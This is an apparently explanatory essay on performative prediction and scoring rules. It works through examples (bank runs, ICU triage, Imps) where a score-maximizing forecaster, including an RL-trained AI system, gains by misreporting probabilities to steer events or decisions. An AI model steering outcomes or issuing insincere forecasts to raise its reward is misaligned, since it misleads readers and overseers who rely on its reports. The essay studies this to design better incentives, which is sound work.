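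## Why the best-scoring report is usually not the fixed point

A forecaster that knows the response function and chooses its report to maximize its expected score will usually report something other than the fixed point, even if there is exactly one and the audience reacts mildly. The first step of the uniqueness argument therefore usually fails for such a forecaster.

### The stake in an honest forecast

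Suppose an event has probability f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7) when the forecast is p. The slope is 0.3 and the only fixed point is 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster that announces 0.7 scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. The honest report therefore gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, because its score is 0.80 higher if the event happens.

The stake is harmless if the forecaster can't influence the event, but this forecaster can. Announcing 0.71 instead of 0.70 raises the event's probability by 0.003, which adds 0.003 × 0.80 = 0.0024 to the forecaster's expected score. The new forecast is wrong by 0.007, but the penalty for an error of that size is only about 0.0001, so a small exaggeration improves the expected score.

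To find how far the exaggeration goes, take any straight-line response f(p) = p* + a(p − p*), with fixed point p* and slope a. Write d for p* − 1/2, the distance of the fixed point from even odds, and x for p − p*, the distance of the report from the fixed point. The true probability is then 1/2 + d + ax, and the forecast is wrong by (1 − a)x. The quadratic identity gives

expected score = 1/2 + 2(d + ax)² − 2(1 − a)²x²

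= 1/2 + 2d² + 4adx − 2(1 − 2a)x².

The first two terms of the last line are the score for honesty. The term 4adx is the gain from making the event more predictable, and it grows in proportion to x. If a is below 1/2, the final term is a net penalty that grows with the square of x, so the gain outweighs it for small departures and the penalty catches up later. The score peaks at x = ad/(1 − 2a), which makes the best report

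p* + a(p* − 1/2)/(1 − 2a),

or the nearest end of the range if this number falls outside 0 to 1.

In the example, the best report is 0.7 + 0.06/0.4 = 0.85. The event then happens with probability 0.745, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.598, compared with 0.58 for an honest report. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Fixed point | Slope | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected score | Score for honesty |
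|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.581 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.598 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.760 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.587 | 0.580 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.344 | 0.282 | 0.587 | 0.580 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In every row but the last, the forecaster moves the event's probability away from even odds. It does this by reporting a probability more extreme than the fixed point when the slope is positive, and a less extreme one when the slope is negative. For example, suppose drivers stay at home when they expect a jam, and the fixed point is 0.7. The forecaster then reports a probability below 0.7, more drivers set out, and the jam becomes slightly more likely.

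Honesty is optimal in the last row because a forecaster that announces 0.5 gets the same score whether or not the event happens, so it has no incentive to influence the event. This is a special case, since moving the fixed point to 0.51 makes the best report 0.5175.

A slope above 1/2 changes the sign of the final term, so the score curves upwards and the best report is always 0 or 1. With a slope of 0.6 and a fixed point of 0.7, the best report is 1, even though the event then fails to happen about one time in eight. If the fixed point is exactly 1/2, the honest report is the worst one available, as it was for the response f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

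In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe a forecaster that misreports in this way as manipulating "towards easier problems". They use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. With its sign reversed, it favours the same reports as the quadratic rule.

In the bank-run example, misreporting also breaks the tie between the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9. Announcing that a run is certain makes the probability of a run 0.946 and scores 0.892, while the best report at the low end, about 0.03, scores 0.844. A forecaster that cares only about its score would therefore announce that a run is certain, and so make one very likely.

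### Every strictly proper rule has this problem

For any strictly proper scoring rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response with slope below 1 whose only fixed point is p*, but under which some other report scores higher than p*.

The proof uses the straight-line responses above, with slopes close to 1. At a slope of exactly 1, every forecast comes true, so the forecaster can choose the honest answer with the highest score. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score for honesty is a strictly convex function of the probability, so some other answer p′ scores higher than p*. Lowering the slope very slightly makes p* the only fixed point but hardly changes the expected score for announcing p′, so p′ still scores higher. For example, with the quadratic rule, a fixed point of 0.7 and a slope of 0.95, announcing 0.9 brings about a probability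 of 0.89 and has an expected score of 0.804, compared with 0.58 for announcing 0.7 honestly.

This construction needs an audience that follows the forecast almost point for point. To cover weaker influence, Oesterheld and colleagues use a result by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, who showed in 2007 that every proper rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Here G(p) is the expected score for an honest report of p, and g(p) is the slope of G. The number g(p) is also the forecaster's stake, meaning the difference between what it earns if the event happens and what it earns if it doesn't. For the quadratic rule, g(p) = 4(p − 1/2), which gives the stake of 0.80 at 0.7. Replacing q by f(p) and differentiating shows how the expected score changes with the report:

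rate of change = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The first term is the reward for moving closer to the truth, which is zero at a fixed point. The second is the forecaster's influence multiplied by its stake. The two terms must add up to zero at any best report strictly between 0 and 1, so a fixed point there can be the best report only if f′(p) = 0 (small changes in the forecast have no effect) or g(p) = 0 (the forecaster has no stake).

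Oesterheld and colleagues show that both cases are rare. They draw the response function at random from a distribution over smooth curves in which, at any given point, each particular combination of value and slope has probability zero. Then, with probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is a best report. One distribution that meets this condition is a Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random smooth curves, restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1.

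For a single probability, a strictly proper rule has at most one forecast at which the stake is zero, and a random curve has no chance of crossing the diagonal exactly there. The other possibility is that the curve crosses the diagonal with a slope of zero, which requires f(p) = p and f′(p) = 0 at the same p. These are two equations with one unknown, and a random curve almost never satisfies both. For more than two outcomes, the slope becomes a matrix, and a similar count of equations and unknowns gives the same result.

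The theorem depends heavily on its assumption of randomness, which gives flat responses a probability of zero. If nobody reads a forecast, its response is flat and honesty is optimal, as in the ordinary theory of scoring rules. Flat responses may well describe most of the questions people ask. The theorem also excludes best reports of exactly 0 or 1, so an honest forecast that the sun will rise can still be optimal. When a forecast does affect the outcome, the theorem implies that honesty is optimal only by coincidence, but it doesn't show whether the typical error is a hundredth of a percentage point or twenty points.

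### Penalties for misreporting

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already studied two specific audiences and also let the person asking for the forecast audit the forecaster. In Chan's "drift" model, the event has a baseline probability before any forecast, and the forecast moves that probability part of the way towards the forecast value. This is the straight-line response again, with the baseline as its fixed point. An audit is more likely to expose a misreport the further the report lies from the baseline, and a forecaster who is exposed receives a penalty c.

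Chan proves that the honest report is still not even a local maximum of the expected reward, unless the baseline is 0, 1/2 or 1. This holds for every c and every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically. The expected fine and the scoring rule's own penalty are both smallest at the honest report, so very small misreports barely change them, and neither cancels the gain from the first small exaggeration.

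Audits do shrink the misreport, though. For the quadratic rule, Chan's formula for the best report matches the one above when c is zero. Suppose the chance of exposure is the squared distance between the report and the baseline, and the fine equals the range of the score. With a fixed point of 0.7 and a slope of 0.3, audits lower the best report from 0.85 to 0.743. A fine ten times as large lowers it to 0.706, which most readers would accept as honest.

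Chan also finds that honesty is exactly optimal if the forecaster receives a flat fee whatever happens and all the incentives come from the audit. But the auditor must be able to compare the report with the true probability, and anyone who can do that has less need of a forecaster. Chan acknowledges this assumption and adds that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

In Chan's "reversion" model, confident forecasts pull the probability back towards 1/2, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. If the baseline is 0.8 and the forecaster announces 0.8, the probability falls to about 0.69. The fixed point is about 0.73. Under the quadratic rule, with no audits, the best report is about 0.68, and the event then has a probability of 0.76. In the election example, the forecaster understates the favourite's chances so that more supporters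 vote.

Chan counts a report as honest if it equals the baseline. In the reversion model, the baseline is wrong by 11 percentage points once announced, so readers would be worse off if experts reported it. The proof that experts will not do so is therefore less troubling in this model than it sounds. But the calculation shows that the forecaster does not report the fixed point either.

Chan numerically compared three common rules (quadratic, spherical and logarithmic), and none was clearly best. In the drift model, no rule kept the best report closest to the baseline for every event. In the reversion model, the logarithmic rule did worse than the other two. So someone who doesn't know how the audience reacts has little basis for choosing among them.

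### Asking about each possible decision separately

Another way to remove the forecaster's influence is to ask what would happen under each decision the audience might take. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, the probability of success under a given decision does not depend on the forecast, so each question has a single correct answer.

The forecaster can still influence which action the audience takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast of success. The true probabilities are 0.5 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. If the forecaster reports both correctly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected Brier score (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) is −0.25. If the forecaster lowers its report for the first action to 0.2, the decision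 maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.19. Nobody can check the false forecast against an outcome, because the decision maker never takes the first action.

Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the rule scores only the forecast for the action taken, and an inaccurate forecast of an easy event can score higher than an accurate forecast of a hard one. Then, for some audiences, the forecaster has a reason to misreport even the forecast for the action the audience ends up taking. The proof uses an audience that takes the hard-to-predict action whenever the forecast is close to correct. These questions have unique correct answers by construction, so uniqueness does not guarantee the first step of the argument here either.

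### How large the error can be

Setting the rate of change to zero and rearranging gives the error of a best report strictly between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

The error is the influence times the stake, divided by g′(p), which measures how steeply the rule penalises inaccuracy. For the quadratic rule, this is f′(p)(p − 1/2). Oesterheld and colleagues turn this formula into an upper bound that also covers reports of 0 and 1 and questions with many outcomes. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the error of the best-scoring report is at most L times the size of the stake, divided by a lower bound on the steepness.

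For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, the bound on the error is L times the report's distance from 1/2. With slope 0.3, the bound is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which exactly equals the gap between the report of 0.85 and the resulting probability of 0.745. With slope 0.6, the bound is 0.3, but the actual error is only 0.12 because the forecaster can't report a probability above 1.

A second bound limits the distance between the best report and the fixed point. A report at distance D from the fixed point brings about a probability at most LD from the fixed point, so the report's error is at least (1 − L)D. Hence D is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the example this bound is 0.105/0.7 = 0.15, which again equals the actual distance. In the self-defeating case with fixed point 0.7 and slope −0.4, the bound is about 0.10, but the distance is only 0.04.

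The first bound is somewhat reassuring for questions where forecasts have little influence. Since no report is more than 1/2 away from even odds, the error under the quadratic rule is at most L/2. If L is 0.02, so that a one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most 0.02 points, the best-scoring report is within one percentage point of the truth. But anyone relying on this bound has to know L, and in this model only the forecaster does.

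The logarithmic rule has a tighter bound of about 0.22L. With a fixed point of 0.7 and a slope of 0.3, the best report under this rule is about 0.795, and the event happens with probability 0.73. With a slope of 0.6, the best report is about 0.94, and the probability is 0.84. The rule never leads the forecaster to report certainty about an uncertain event, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. Some other rules can reduce the error on yes-or-no questions much further, but they have serious practical drawbacks.

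A small absolute error can still mislead people about rare events. Suppose the fixed point is 0.01 and the slope is 0.3. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is about 0.0029, and the true probability is then about 0.0079. An insurer who relied on the report would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly three. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is 0, and the true probability is then 0.007. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that errors under the logarithmic rule stay large for fixed points close to 0 and 1 when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't).

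When the slope can be close to 1, the second bound becomes useless. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper rule, the distance between the best-scoring report and the fixed point can then be almost as large as the whole range. The risk of a run at another bank could follow a mirror image of the function they draw to illustrate this. It is 0.2 for any forecast up to 0.2, and above that it rises by 0.97 points for each point of the forecast. The only fixed point is 0.2. If the forecaster announces 1, the probability of a run is 0.976 and the average quadratic score is 0.952, compared with 0.68 for announcing 0.2.

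The forecast of 1 is wrong by less than three percentage points, so such forecasts would have a good track record, and an asker who checked only for accuracy would accept this one. Yet by making it, the forecaster has turned a bank that would probably have survived into one that almost certainly fails. The question has a single fixed point, but the forecaster didn't report it.

### Simulations with simple audiences

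Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best reports for straight-line responses with slopes from 0 to 1 and fixed points across the whole range, and plotted the errors on heat maps by slope and fixed point. Under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, the largest error for a given slope equals the theoretical bound for slopes up to 1/2. At steeper slopes, the largest error falls because almost any report comes close to being true.

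For the quadratic rule, the formula for the best report explains this shape. At a slope of 0.3, the error is largest, at 0.15, when the fixed point is about 0.21 or 0.79. It shrinks as the fixed point moves toward 1/2, because the forecaster gains less by exaggerating, and also as it moves toward 0 or 1, because there is less room to exaggerate. Over all slopes, the error can reach about 0.25, when the slope is 1/2 and the fixed point is close to 1/2.

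The researchers then turned to questions with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear responses. For each outcome in a response, they drew a distribution uniformly from all possible ones to be the result if the forecaster announced that outcome as certain. They abandoned 52 runs that took more than two minutes, which left 948.

On average, the best report under the quadratic rule was 0.100 away from the true distribution and 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. On the same scale, the distance between 0.85 and 0.745 in the yes-or-no example is 0.148, because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" each differ by 0.105. The errors varied widely, with a quarter below 0.042 and another quarter above 0.138.

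The bound that uses only the Lipschitz constant was very loose for five outcomes, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. A version that also uses the distance between the report and the uniform distribution exceeded the error by only 0.064, but nobody can calculate it until the forecaster has reported. The error correlated somewhat more with how far the fixed point was from uniform (0.41) than with how strongly the audience could react (0.31). So knowing that an audience reacts mildly is not enough to tell how accurate the best report will be.

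These models show that the incentive can produce errors of several percentage points even with ordinary scoring rules and simple responses, but not how large the errors would be for actual forecasts of elections or bank runs. The average of 0.100 depends on how the researchers drew the responses, and their method produces audiences with considerable influence. If a forecaster announces one outcome as certain instead of another, the resulting distribution is a new random draw, and few real audiences would react that strongly. The linear responses also exclude thresholds, self-reinforcing panics and audiences that stop reacting once forecasts become too extreme to believe.

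### Forecasters that do not know the response or do not use it

So far, the forecaster has known f and used it to choose its report. Real forecasters don't know how their audience will react, but the results don't require certainty. A forecaster that thinks slopes of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely can average the two responses. If both have their fixed point at 0.7, the average is the response with slope 0.3, and the best report is again 0.85. The incentive to report something other than the fixed point disappears if the forecaster believes its forecast has no influence at all.

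A forecaster with a mistaken belief about its influence can make a larger error than one with a correct belief. A forecaster that expects a slope of 0.3 announces 0.85. If nobody reads the forecast, the event happens with probability 0.7, so the error is 0.15, compared with 0.105 if the slope really were 0.3.

A forecaster could also know how the world responds to its report and still choose the report only to match the world, not to change it. Whether an AI system does this depends on its training. Retraining can end at a fixed point, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that other common methods push a system toward the best-scoring report. Policy gradient methods make a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In Q-learning, the system estimates the reward for each possible report and picks the one with the highest estimate. Neither method requires the system to model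 its audience, because the reward already includes the forecast's effect on the event.

How easily a system would learn to misreport this way depends on how much data it has. In the example with slope 0.3, announcing 0.85 instead of 0.7 raises the average score by only 0.018 per question, and the score on a single question varies far more than that. A learner that tried both reports would need roughly 6,000 trials of each before the difference reached twice its standard error. The questions would also have to be alike, and the audience would have to react the same way each time, so a human forecaster would probably never notice the difference.

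Reinforcement learning on that scale is already common for forecasting models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 110,000 training questions, all resolved and all from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecasting agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) also learn from resolved questions, and most of their reward is the Brier score. A new forecast can't change a past event, so the response is flat throughout this training and the reward favours honest forecasts.

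Han and colleagues train agents on events that have not happened yet. Every evening their system generates questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. It stores the agents' forecasts, waits for the outcomes and then updates the agents by reinforcement learning. This removes one of the two barriers to steering, because the forecast now comes before the event. The other remains, because no audience reacts to the forecasts. If the operators published the forecasts to people who could affect the events and kept training on the outcomes, the response would no longer be flat and the reward would favour the same exaggeration as in the worked example.

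## Should a belief that affects its own truth be consistent or accurate?

A forecaster with a fixed point at 0.7 and a response slope of 0.3 minimizes its expected squared error by announcing 0.85. The expected error is then 0.201, compared with 0.21 for the honest report of 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues would call the 0.85 report dishonest, because the event then has a probability of only 0.745. Philosophers have argued over the same conflict between accuracy and consistency in private beliefs, because a person's confidence can also change the facts it concerns. They describe beliefs as credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and often measure inaccuracy by squared error.

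### Promotion, Leap and Imps

The best-known cases come from the philosopher Hilary Greaves's paper *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Konek and Levinstein analyse three of them in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers staff who lack confidence, and Alice can't hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a credence of 1/2 is consistent, meaning that it equals the chance it produces. It is also the most accurate credence, because the expected squared error, (1 − x)³ + x³, is lowest at 1/2. The consistent credence is also the most accurate one here only because the fixed point is 1/2.

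In the example Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence in success is x, his chance of success is also x. Every credence is therefore consistent, but the expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 1/2. The two extremes are equally accurate and more accurate than any other credence, although Bob is certain to fail at 0 and certain to succeed at 1.

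In the Imps example, Emily is looking at a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out in a minute with probability 1 − x/2.

Emily's evidence supports x = 1. Each of the ten then comes out with probability 1/2. She has a credence of 1/2 about each, which is off by 1/2 whatever happens, so her total squared error is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. If she could persuade herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten would come out. She could be certain that they would, and her total error would be 1, all of it from one false belief. In general, if her credences about the ten match their chances, her expected total error is

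(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

This rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, so the only fully consistent credences are the least accurate of this family. Emily would reach them within two rounds of correcting her credences to the current chances, so the trouble isn't that the fixed point is hard to find. Philosophers call her temptation an epistemic bribe. Under squared error, taking the bribe makes her more accurate overall whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse, because n children add n/4 to her error if she is consistent.

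Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, object that this total leaves out most of Emily's beliefs. If she denies that the first child is there, she is also wrong about many compound claims, such as the claim that the first two children are both outside. Counting every proposition she can build from the original eleven, they find that her average squared error is about 0.25 if she follows the evidence and 0.5 if she takes the bribe, which is the largest error any coherent set of credences can have.

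They concede that smaller bribes may still reduce expected error, and one does in this case. If Emily treats the children as independent, a credence of about 0.4 that the first child is there gives an expected average error of 0.2485 on their measure, slightly less than the 0.2498 for following the evidence. Their measure removes the incentive to deny outright that the first child is there, but leaves an incentive to doubt it even though Emily can plainly see the child.

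### Two standards for a rational credence

Both sides can agree that accuracy is what makes credences good. They disagree about how a person should pursue it. The argument for the accuracy standard is:

1. A rational person judges an option by what would result from taking it.
2. Adopting a credence can change the facts.
3. So a person should judge each credence against the facts as they would be if the person held it.
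4. So the rational credence is the one with the lowest expected error once its effects count.

The argument for the consistency standard starts from a different view of what belief is for:

1. A credence is good because it matches the world, however the match came about, and gets no credit for changing the world.
2. So a person with credence x should compare it with the alternatives in the world as it is while the person holds x, where the event has probability f(x).
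3. At that probability, the credence f(x) has the lowest expected error, because squared error is strictly proper.
4. So holding x is rational only if x = f(x).

Machine learning researchers call the forecast that is best by the accuracy standard performatively optimal, and the forecasts that meet the consistency standard performatively stable. Decision theorists have a similar idea, ratifiability, which Richard Jeffrey introduced for choices where an act is evidence about something it can't influence. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) describes a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen".

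Konek and Levinstein defend the consistency standard with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he picks up margarine, he has made a mistake, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective's record says butter, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good when they make the world fit a person's desires, whereas beliefs are good when they fit the world. Denying the child is therefore an effective action for someone who wants only accuracy. But the resulting beliefs are irrational, because Emily would know that credence 1 in all eleven children would be more accurate.

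They compare the bribe to buying your partner socks along with a pill that makes your partner want socks. The gift matches your partner's wishes only because you changed them.

Konek and Levinstein's standard offers limited guidance. If Alice has a credence of 0.3 that she will be promoted, her chance of promotion is 0.7, so she would judge 0.7 to be the best credence, not 1/2. If she keeps correcting her credence, she alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 and never has a reason to adopt 1/2. Konek and Levinstein accept that epistemic rationality tells people "where or where not to be, not what to do".

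The philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejects this approach. He objects that Konek and Levinstein's method would yield norms that nobody should care about, according to *Epistemic Consequentialism*, Talbot's (2018) review of a volume on the subject. Pettigrew accepts that taking the bribe is rational and considers the contrary intuition mistaken. His objection is serious if accuracy is all Emily wants, because consistency makes her beliefs less accurate and has no other benefit for her. It is weaker once she has to act on her beliefs.

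### Credences that people can use

James Joyce, who co-wrote the paper on Imps, gives a separate defence of consistency, based on the idea that credences exist to guide action, for example by setting the prices at which a person would bet. Suppose Emily owns a ticket that pays $100 if there is a child in front of her. With a credence of 0 she should be willing to give it away, but she can see the child and would presumably keep the ticket. Joyce calls a credence that its holder would not use in this way a "sham". To exclude shams, he requires credences to be ratifiable, which means that, supposing a person will adopt them, no alternative has better expected accuracy. Taking the bribe fails this test, because if Emily takes it, a credence of 1 in the visible child is more accurate than 0.

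The test is too strict for people who are unsure what their own credences are. They could always improve their accuracy by becoming certain about their own state of mind, so none of their credences would pass. Forecasters who know the number they publish do not have this problem.

In *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, Sylvan doubts that norms for betting extend to ordinary belief, but agrees with Joyce that estimates and bets aim at accuracy. Joyce's defence may therefore suit published forecasts better than the private beliefs it was meant for, since people use published probabilities to set prices, buy insurance and decide whether to withdraw their money.

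### Accuracy and incoherent credences

The accuracy standard can also require credences that violate the laws of probability. Caie first argued for this in 2013 and notes it in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*. It happens in a variant of Promotion that Konek and Levinstein discuss, where Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence in promotion is below 1/2, and certain not to otherwise.

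If Alice's credences in promotion and no promotion must add up to 1, her most accurate option is 1/2 for each. Her boss then does not promote her, and her total squared error is 0.5. If she instead has a credence of 1/2 in promotion and 1 in no promotion, which add up to 1.5, her boss still does not promote her, but her error is only 0.25.

Carr replies in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* by distinguishing accuracy comparisons that include a credence's effects from those that hold the facts fixed. With the facts fixed, credences of 1/4 and 3/4 are more accurate than 1/2 and 1 whether or not Alice is promoted. The error is 0.125 instead of 0.25 if she isn't, and 1.125 instead of 1.25 if she is. The usual accuracy argument for coherence relies on comparisons of this kind. But if Alice actually lowered her credence to 1/4, her boss would promote her and her error would rise from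 0.25 to 1.125. In such cases, the usual argument for coherence is therefore available to someone who holds the consistency standard but not to someone who holds the accuracy standard.

The consistency standard also has a problem here, because no credence matches the result it produces. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice can't be rational in this situation. They compare her to Betsy, who must choose between two buttons with sensors that detect her preferences. The button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. Nobody concludes from this that preferring the smaller payment is rational. The comparison is fair, but a forecaster whose audience reacted this way would have no honest number to announce.

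Caie does not think that incoherence alone refutes the accuracy standard, since a simple theory that works well elsewhere may lead to surprising discoveries. Caie's main objection is that people often can't consider every way the truth might depend on their credences. When they can't, the expected accuracy of some options is undefined, and Caie argues that the standard then permits every credence, forbids every credence or can't be used to assess any of them.

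### Same evidence, different beliefs

Leap also bears on the "uniqueness thesis" in epistemology, the view that a body of evidence supports at most one attitude towards a proposition. This thesis differs from the uniqueness argument about fixed points. Matthew Kopec, in *A Counterexample to the Uniqueness Thesis* (2015), and other philosophers have argued that self-fulfilling beliefs refute the thesis. Suppose two people face identical chasms and have the same evidence about how confidence affects jumping. One has a credence of 0.2 in success and the other 0.9, and each credence equals that person's chance of success. Neither has misread the evidence, yet they disagree about how likely such a jump is to succeed.

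The best reply is that the jumpers no longer have the same evidence. Konek and Levinstein assume that people can tell what their own credences are, so one jumper's evidence includes having a credence of 0.2 and the other's includes having a credence of 0.9. Each person's total evidence then supports exactly one credence. This reply saves the thesis for people who have already formed a belief. But before the jumpers formed theirs, they had the same evidence, and it implied only that any credence would match the chance. The evidence that now separates them is a result of their disagreement, so it can't have been their reason for disagreeing.

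Two newspapers with the same data about the bank from the first example could likewise publish forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, and each would be correct for its own readers if the two audiences were separate.

### Why a fixed point counts as honest

The dispute is hard to settle for private beliefs because the belief itself changes the facts. With a forecast, the announcement changes them, and a forecaster can announce a probability it doesn't believe. In the opening example, a forecaster that announces 0.85 expects the event to have a probability of 0.745. The announcement is therefore insincere in the ordinary sense, even if the accuracy standard is right about beliefs. A forecaster that knows the response function can sincerely announce only a fixed point. Someone who holds the accuracy standard can still say that 0.85 was the better number to announce, but not that the forecaster believed it.

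Some AI systems may have no beliefs apart from their outputs, so the argument from sincerity would not apply to them. Joyce's point about use still applies, with the reader in place of the believer. A reader who trusts the forecast of 0.85 would pay up to $85 for a ticket worth $74.50 on average. At the fixed point of 0.7, the reader would pay up to $70 for a ticket worth $70 on average. The 0.85 forecast has a lower squared error because it makes the event more predictable, not because it describes the event's probability more accurately, so the lower error doesn't help this reader.

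## Whether other scoring rules or rival forecasters restore honest reports

Readers are better off with a fixed point than with the best-scoring report. Someone who pays for forecasts, or trains a system to make them, may therefore look for a reward that makes the two coincide. The classical theory of scoring rules offers little help because it assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Boeken and colleagues point out that McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly states that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event.

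### A better rule for a single forecaster

For a yes-or-no question, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to the truth as the asker wants. The error of a best report p strictly between 0 and 1 is f′(p)g(p)/g′(p), where f is the audience's response and g(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event. The asker can't choose f but can choose g. If g(p) = e^(Kp) for some positive number K, then g(p)/g′(p) equals 1/K at every p. The error is then at most L/K, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, so the asker can reduce this bound by choosing a larger K.

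Oesterheld and colleagues use this exponential rule to prove that, for any L and any tolerated error, some strictly proper rule keeps the best report within that error of the true probability. If L is below 1, a rule can also keep the report within any chosen distance of the unique fixed point. A forecaster who announces p under the exponential rule receives

e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't.

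The event in the earlier example has a fixed point of 0.7 and a slope of 0.3. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster announces 0.85 and the true probability is 0.745. Under the exponential rule with K = 30, the forecaster announces about 0.714 and the true probability is about 0.704.

The drawback is that the penalty for the same error varies enormously. The penalty for overstating a probability by one percentage point is proportional to e^(Kp), where p is the true probability. With K = 30, it is about 150 times as large at p = 2/3 as at p = 1/2. If the slope can be as high as 0.9, keeping the error within one point requires K = 90, and the ratio rises to about 3.3 million. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody would realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. An AI system trained on such a rule might become much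 worse at forecasting probabilities near 1/2.

They also prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. To keep the error small for every audience with Lipschitz constant L, the stake must grow by a fixed proportion over each short stretch of probabilities, and therefore exponentially. Their formula gives a minimum for the ratio between the highest and lowest penalty for a small misreport. For L = 1 and true probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, the ratio must be at least 7 if the tolerated error is 0.01, at least 1,100 if it is 0.005, and more than 10^20 if it is 0.001. A ratio of 7 would be tolerable, but the exponential rule has a ratio of about 10^21 when the tolerated error is 0.01. The theorem leaves open whether another rule could achieve that accuracy with a much lower ratio.

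Keeping the forecaster's error small also doesn't prevent a bad outcome when a question has several fixed points. An honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the probability, so the score is greatest at either the lowest or the highest fixed point. Under the exponential rule it is always greatest at the highest one, because the forecaster always earns more if the event happens. For the bank with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, a forecaster scored by this rule with K = 30 would announce about 0.94, and the run would then have a probability of about 0.92. If the newspaper asked instead for the probability that the bank survives, the same rule would lead the forecaster to the fixed point where the bank probably survives.

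### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every audience with a given Lipschitz constant. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with a geometric argument. A forecast for an election with three candidates is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certain victory for one candidate. The expected score for an honest forecast, G, can be pictured as a height above each point, with contour lines connecting forecasts that have the same G.

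If the forecaster announces a point q and the true distribution lies slightly sideways of it, along the contour line of G through q, the expected score is still about G(q), because a report's expected score changes very little as the true distribution moves in that direction. If the audience reacts to a sideways move in the forecast by shifting the true distribution uphill, towards higher values of G, the forecaster can gain by announcing a forecast that is wrong sideways. Every strictly proper rule has contour lines, so for each one there is an audience that lets the forecaster gain from such a misreport. The argument doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, where forecasts lie on a line and there is no sideways direction.

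For audiences that react weakly, the minimum error in the proof is only about 0.013L, measured as the straight-line distance between two lists of three probabilities. The quadratic rule's upper bound on error for three outcomes is about 0.82L, more than sixty times as large. The theorem therefore rules out perfect accuracy but allows rules that are far more accurate than the usual ones. It also assumes that the asker knows only L. Someone who knows more about how the audience reacts could design a rule for that audience.

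### Asking what would happen under each action

A reader can also ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, but the forecaster may then lie to influence which action the reader takes. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts an example of such a lie from Othman and Sandholm (2010). The chances of success are the same as in the earlier example, 0.5 under the first action and 0.25 under the second, but the forecaster is paid by the logarithmic rule. Honesty leads the reader to the first action and earns ln 0.5 = −0.693 on average. If the forecaster announces 0.2 for the first action, the reader takes the second, and the expected score is

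0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie halves the reader's chance of success and raises the forecaster's score.

Hudson also gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is a fixed point here, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care. With that forecast, 90% of these patients die.

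Asking for two forecasts doesn't remove the problem. Under the quadratic rule, an accurate forecast scores 0.82 on average without extra care and 0.68 with it. The forecaster therefore does best by truthfully announcing a 90% risk without extra care and falsely announcing a higher risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, so no outcome can show that the second forecast was false.

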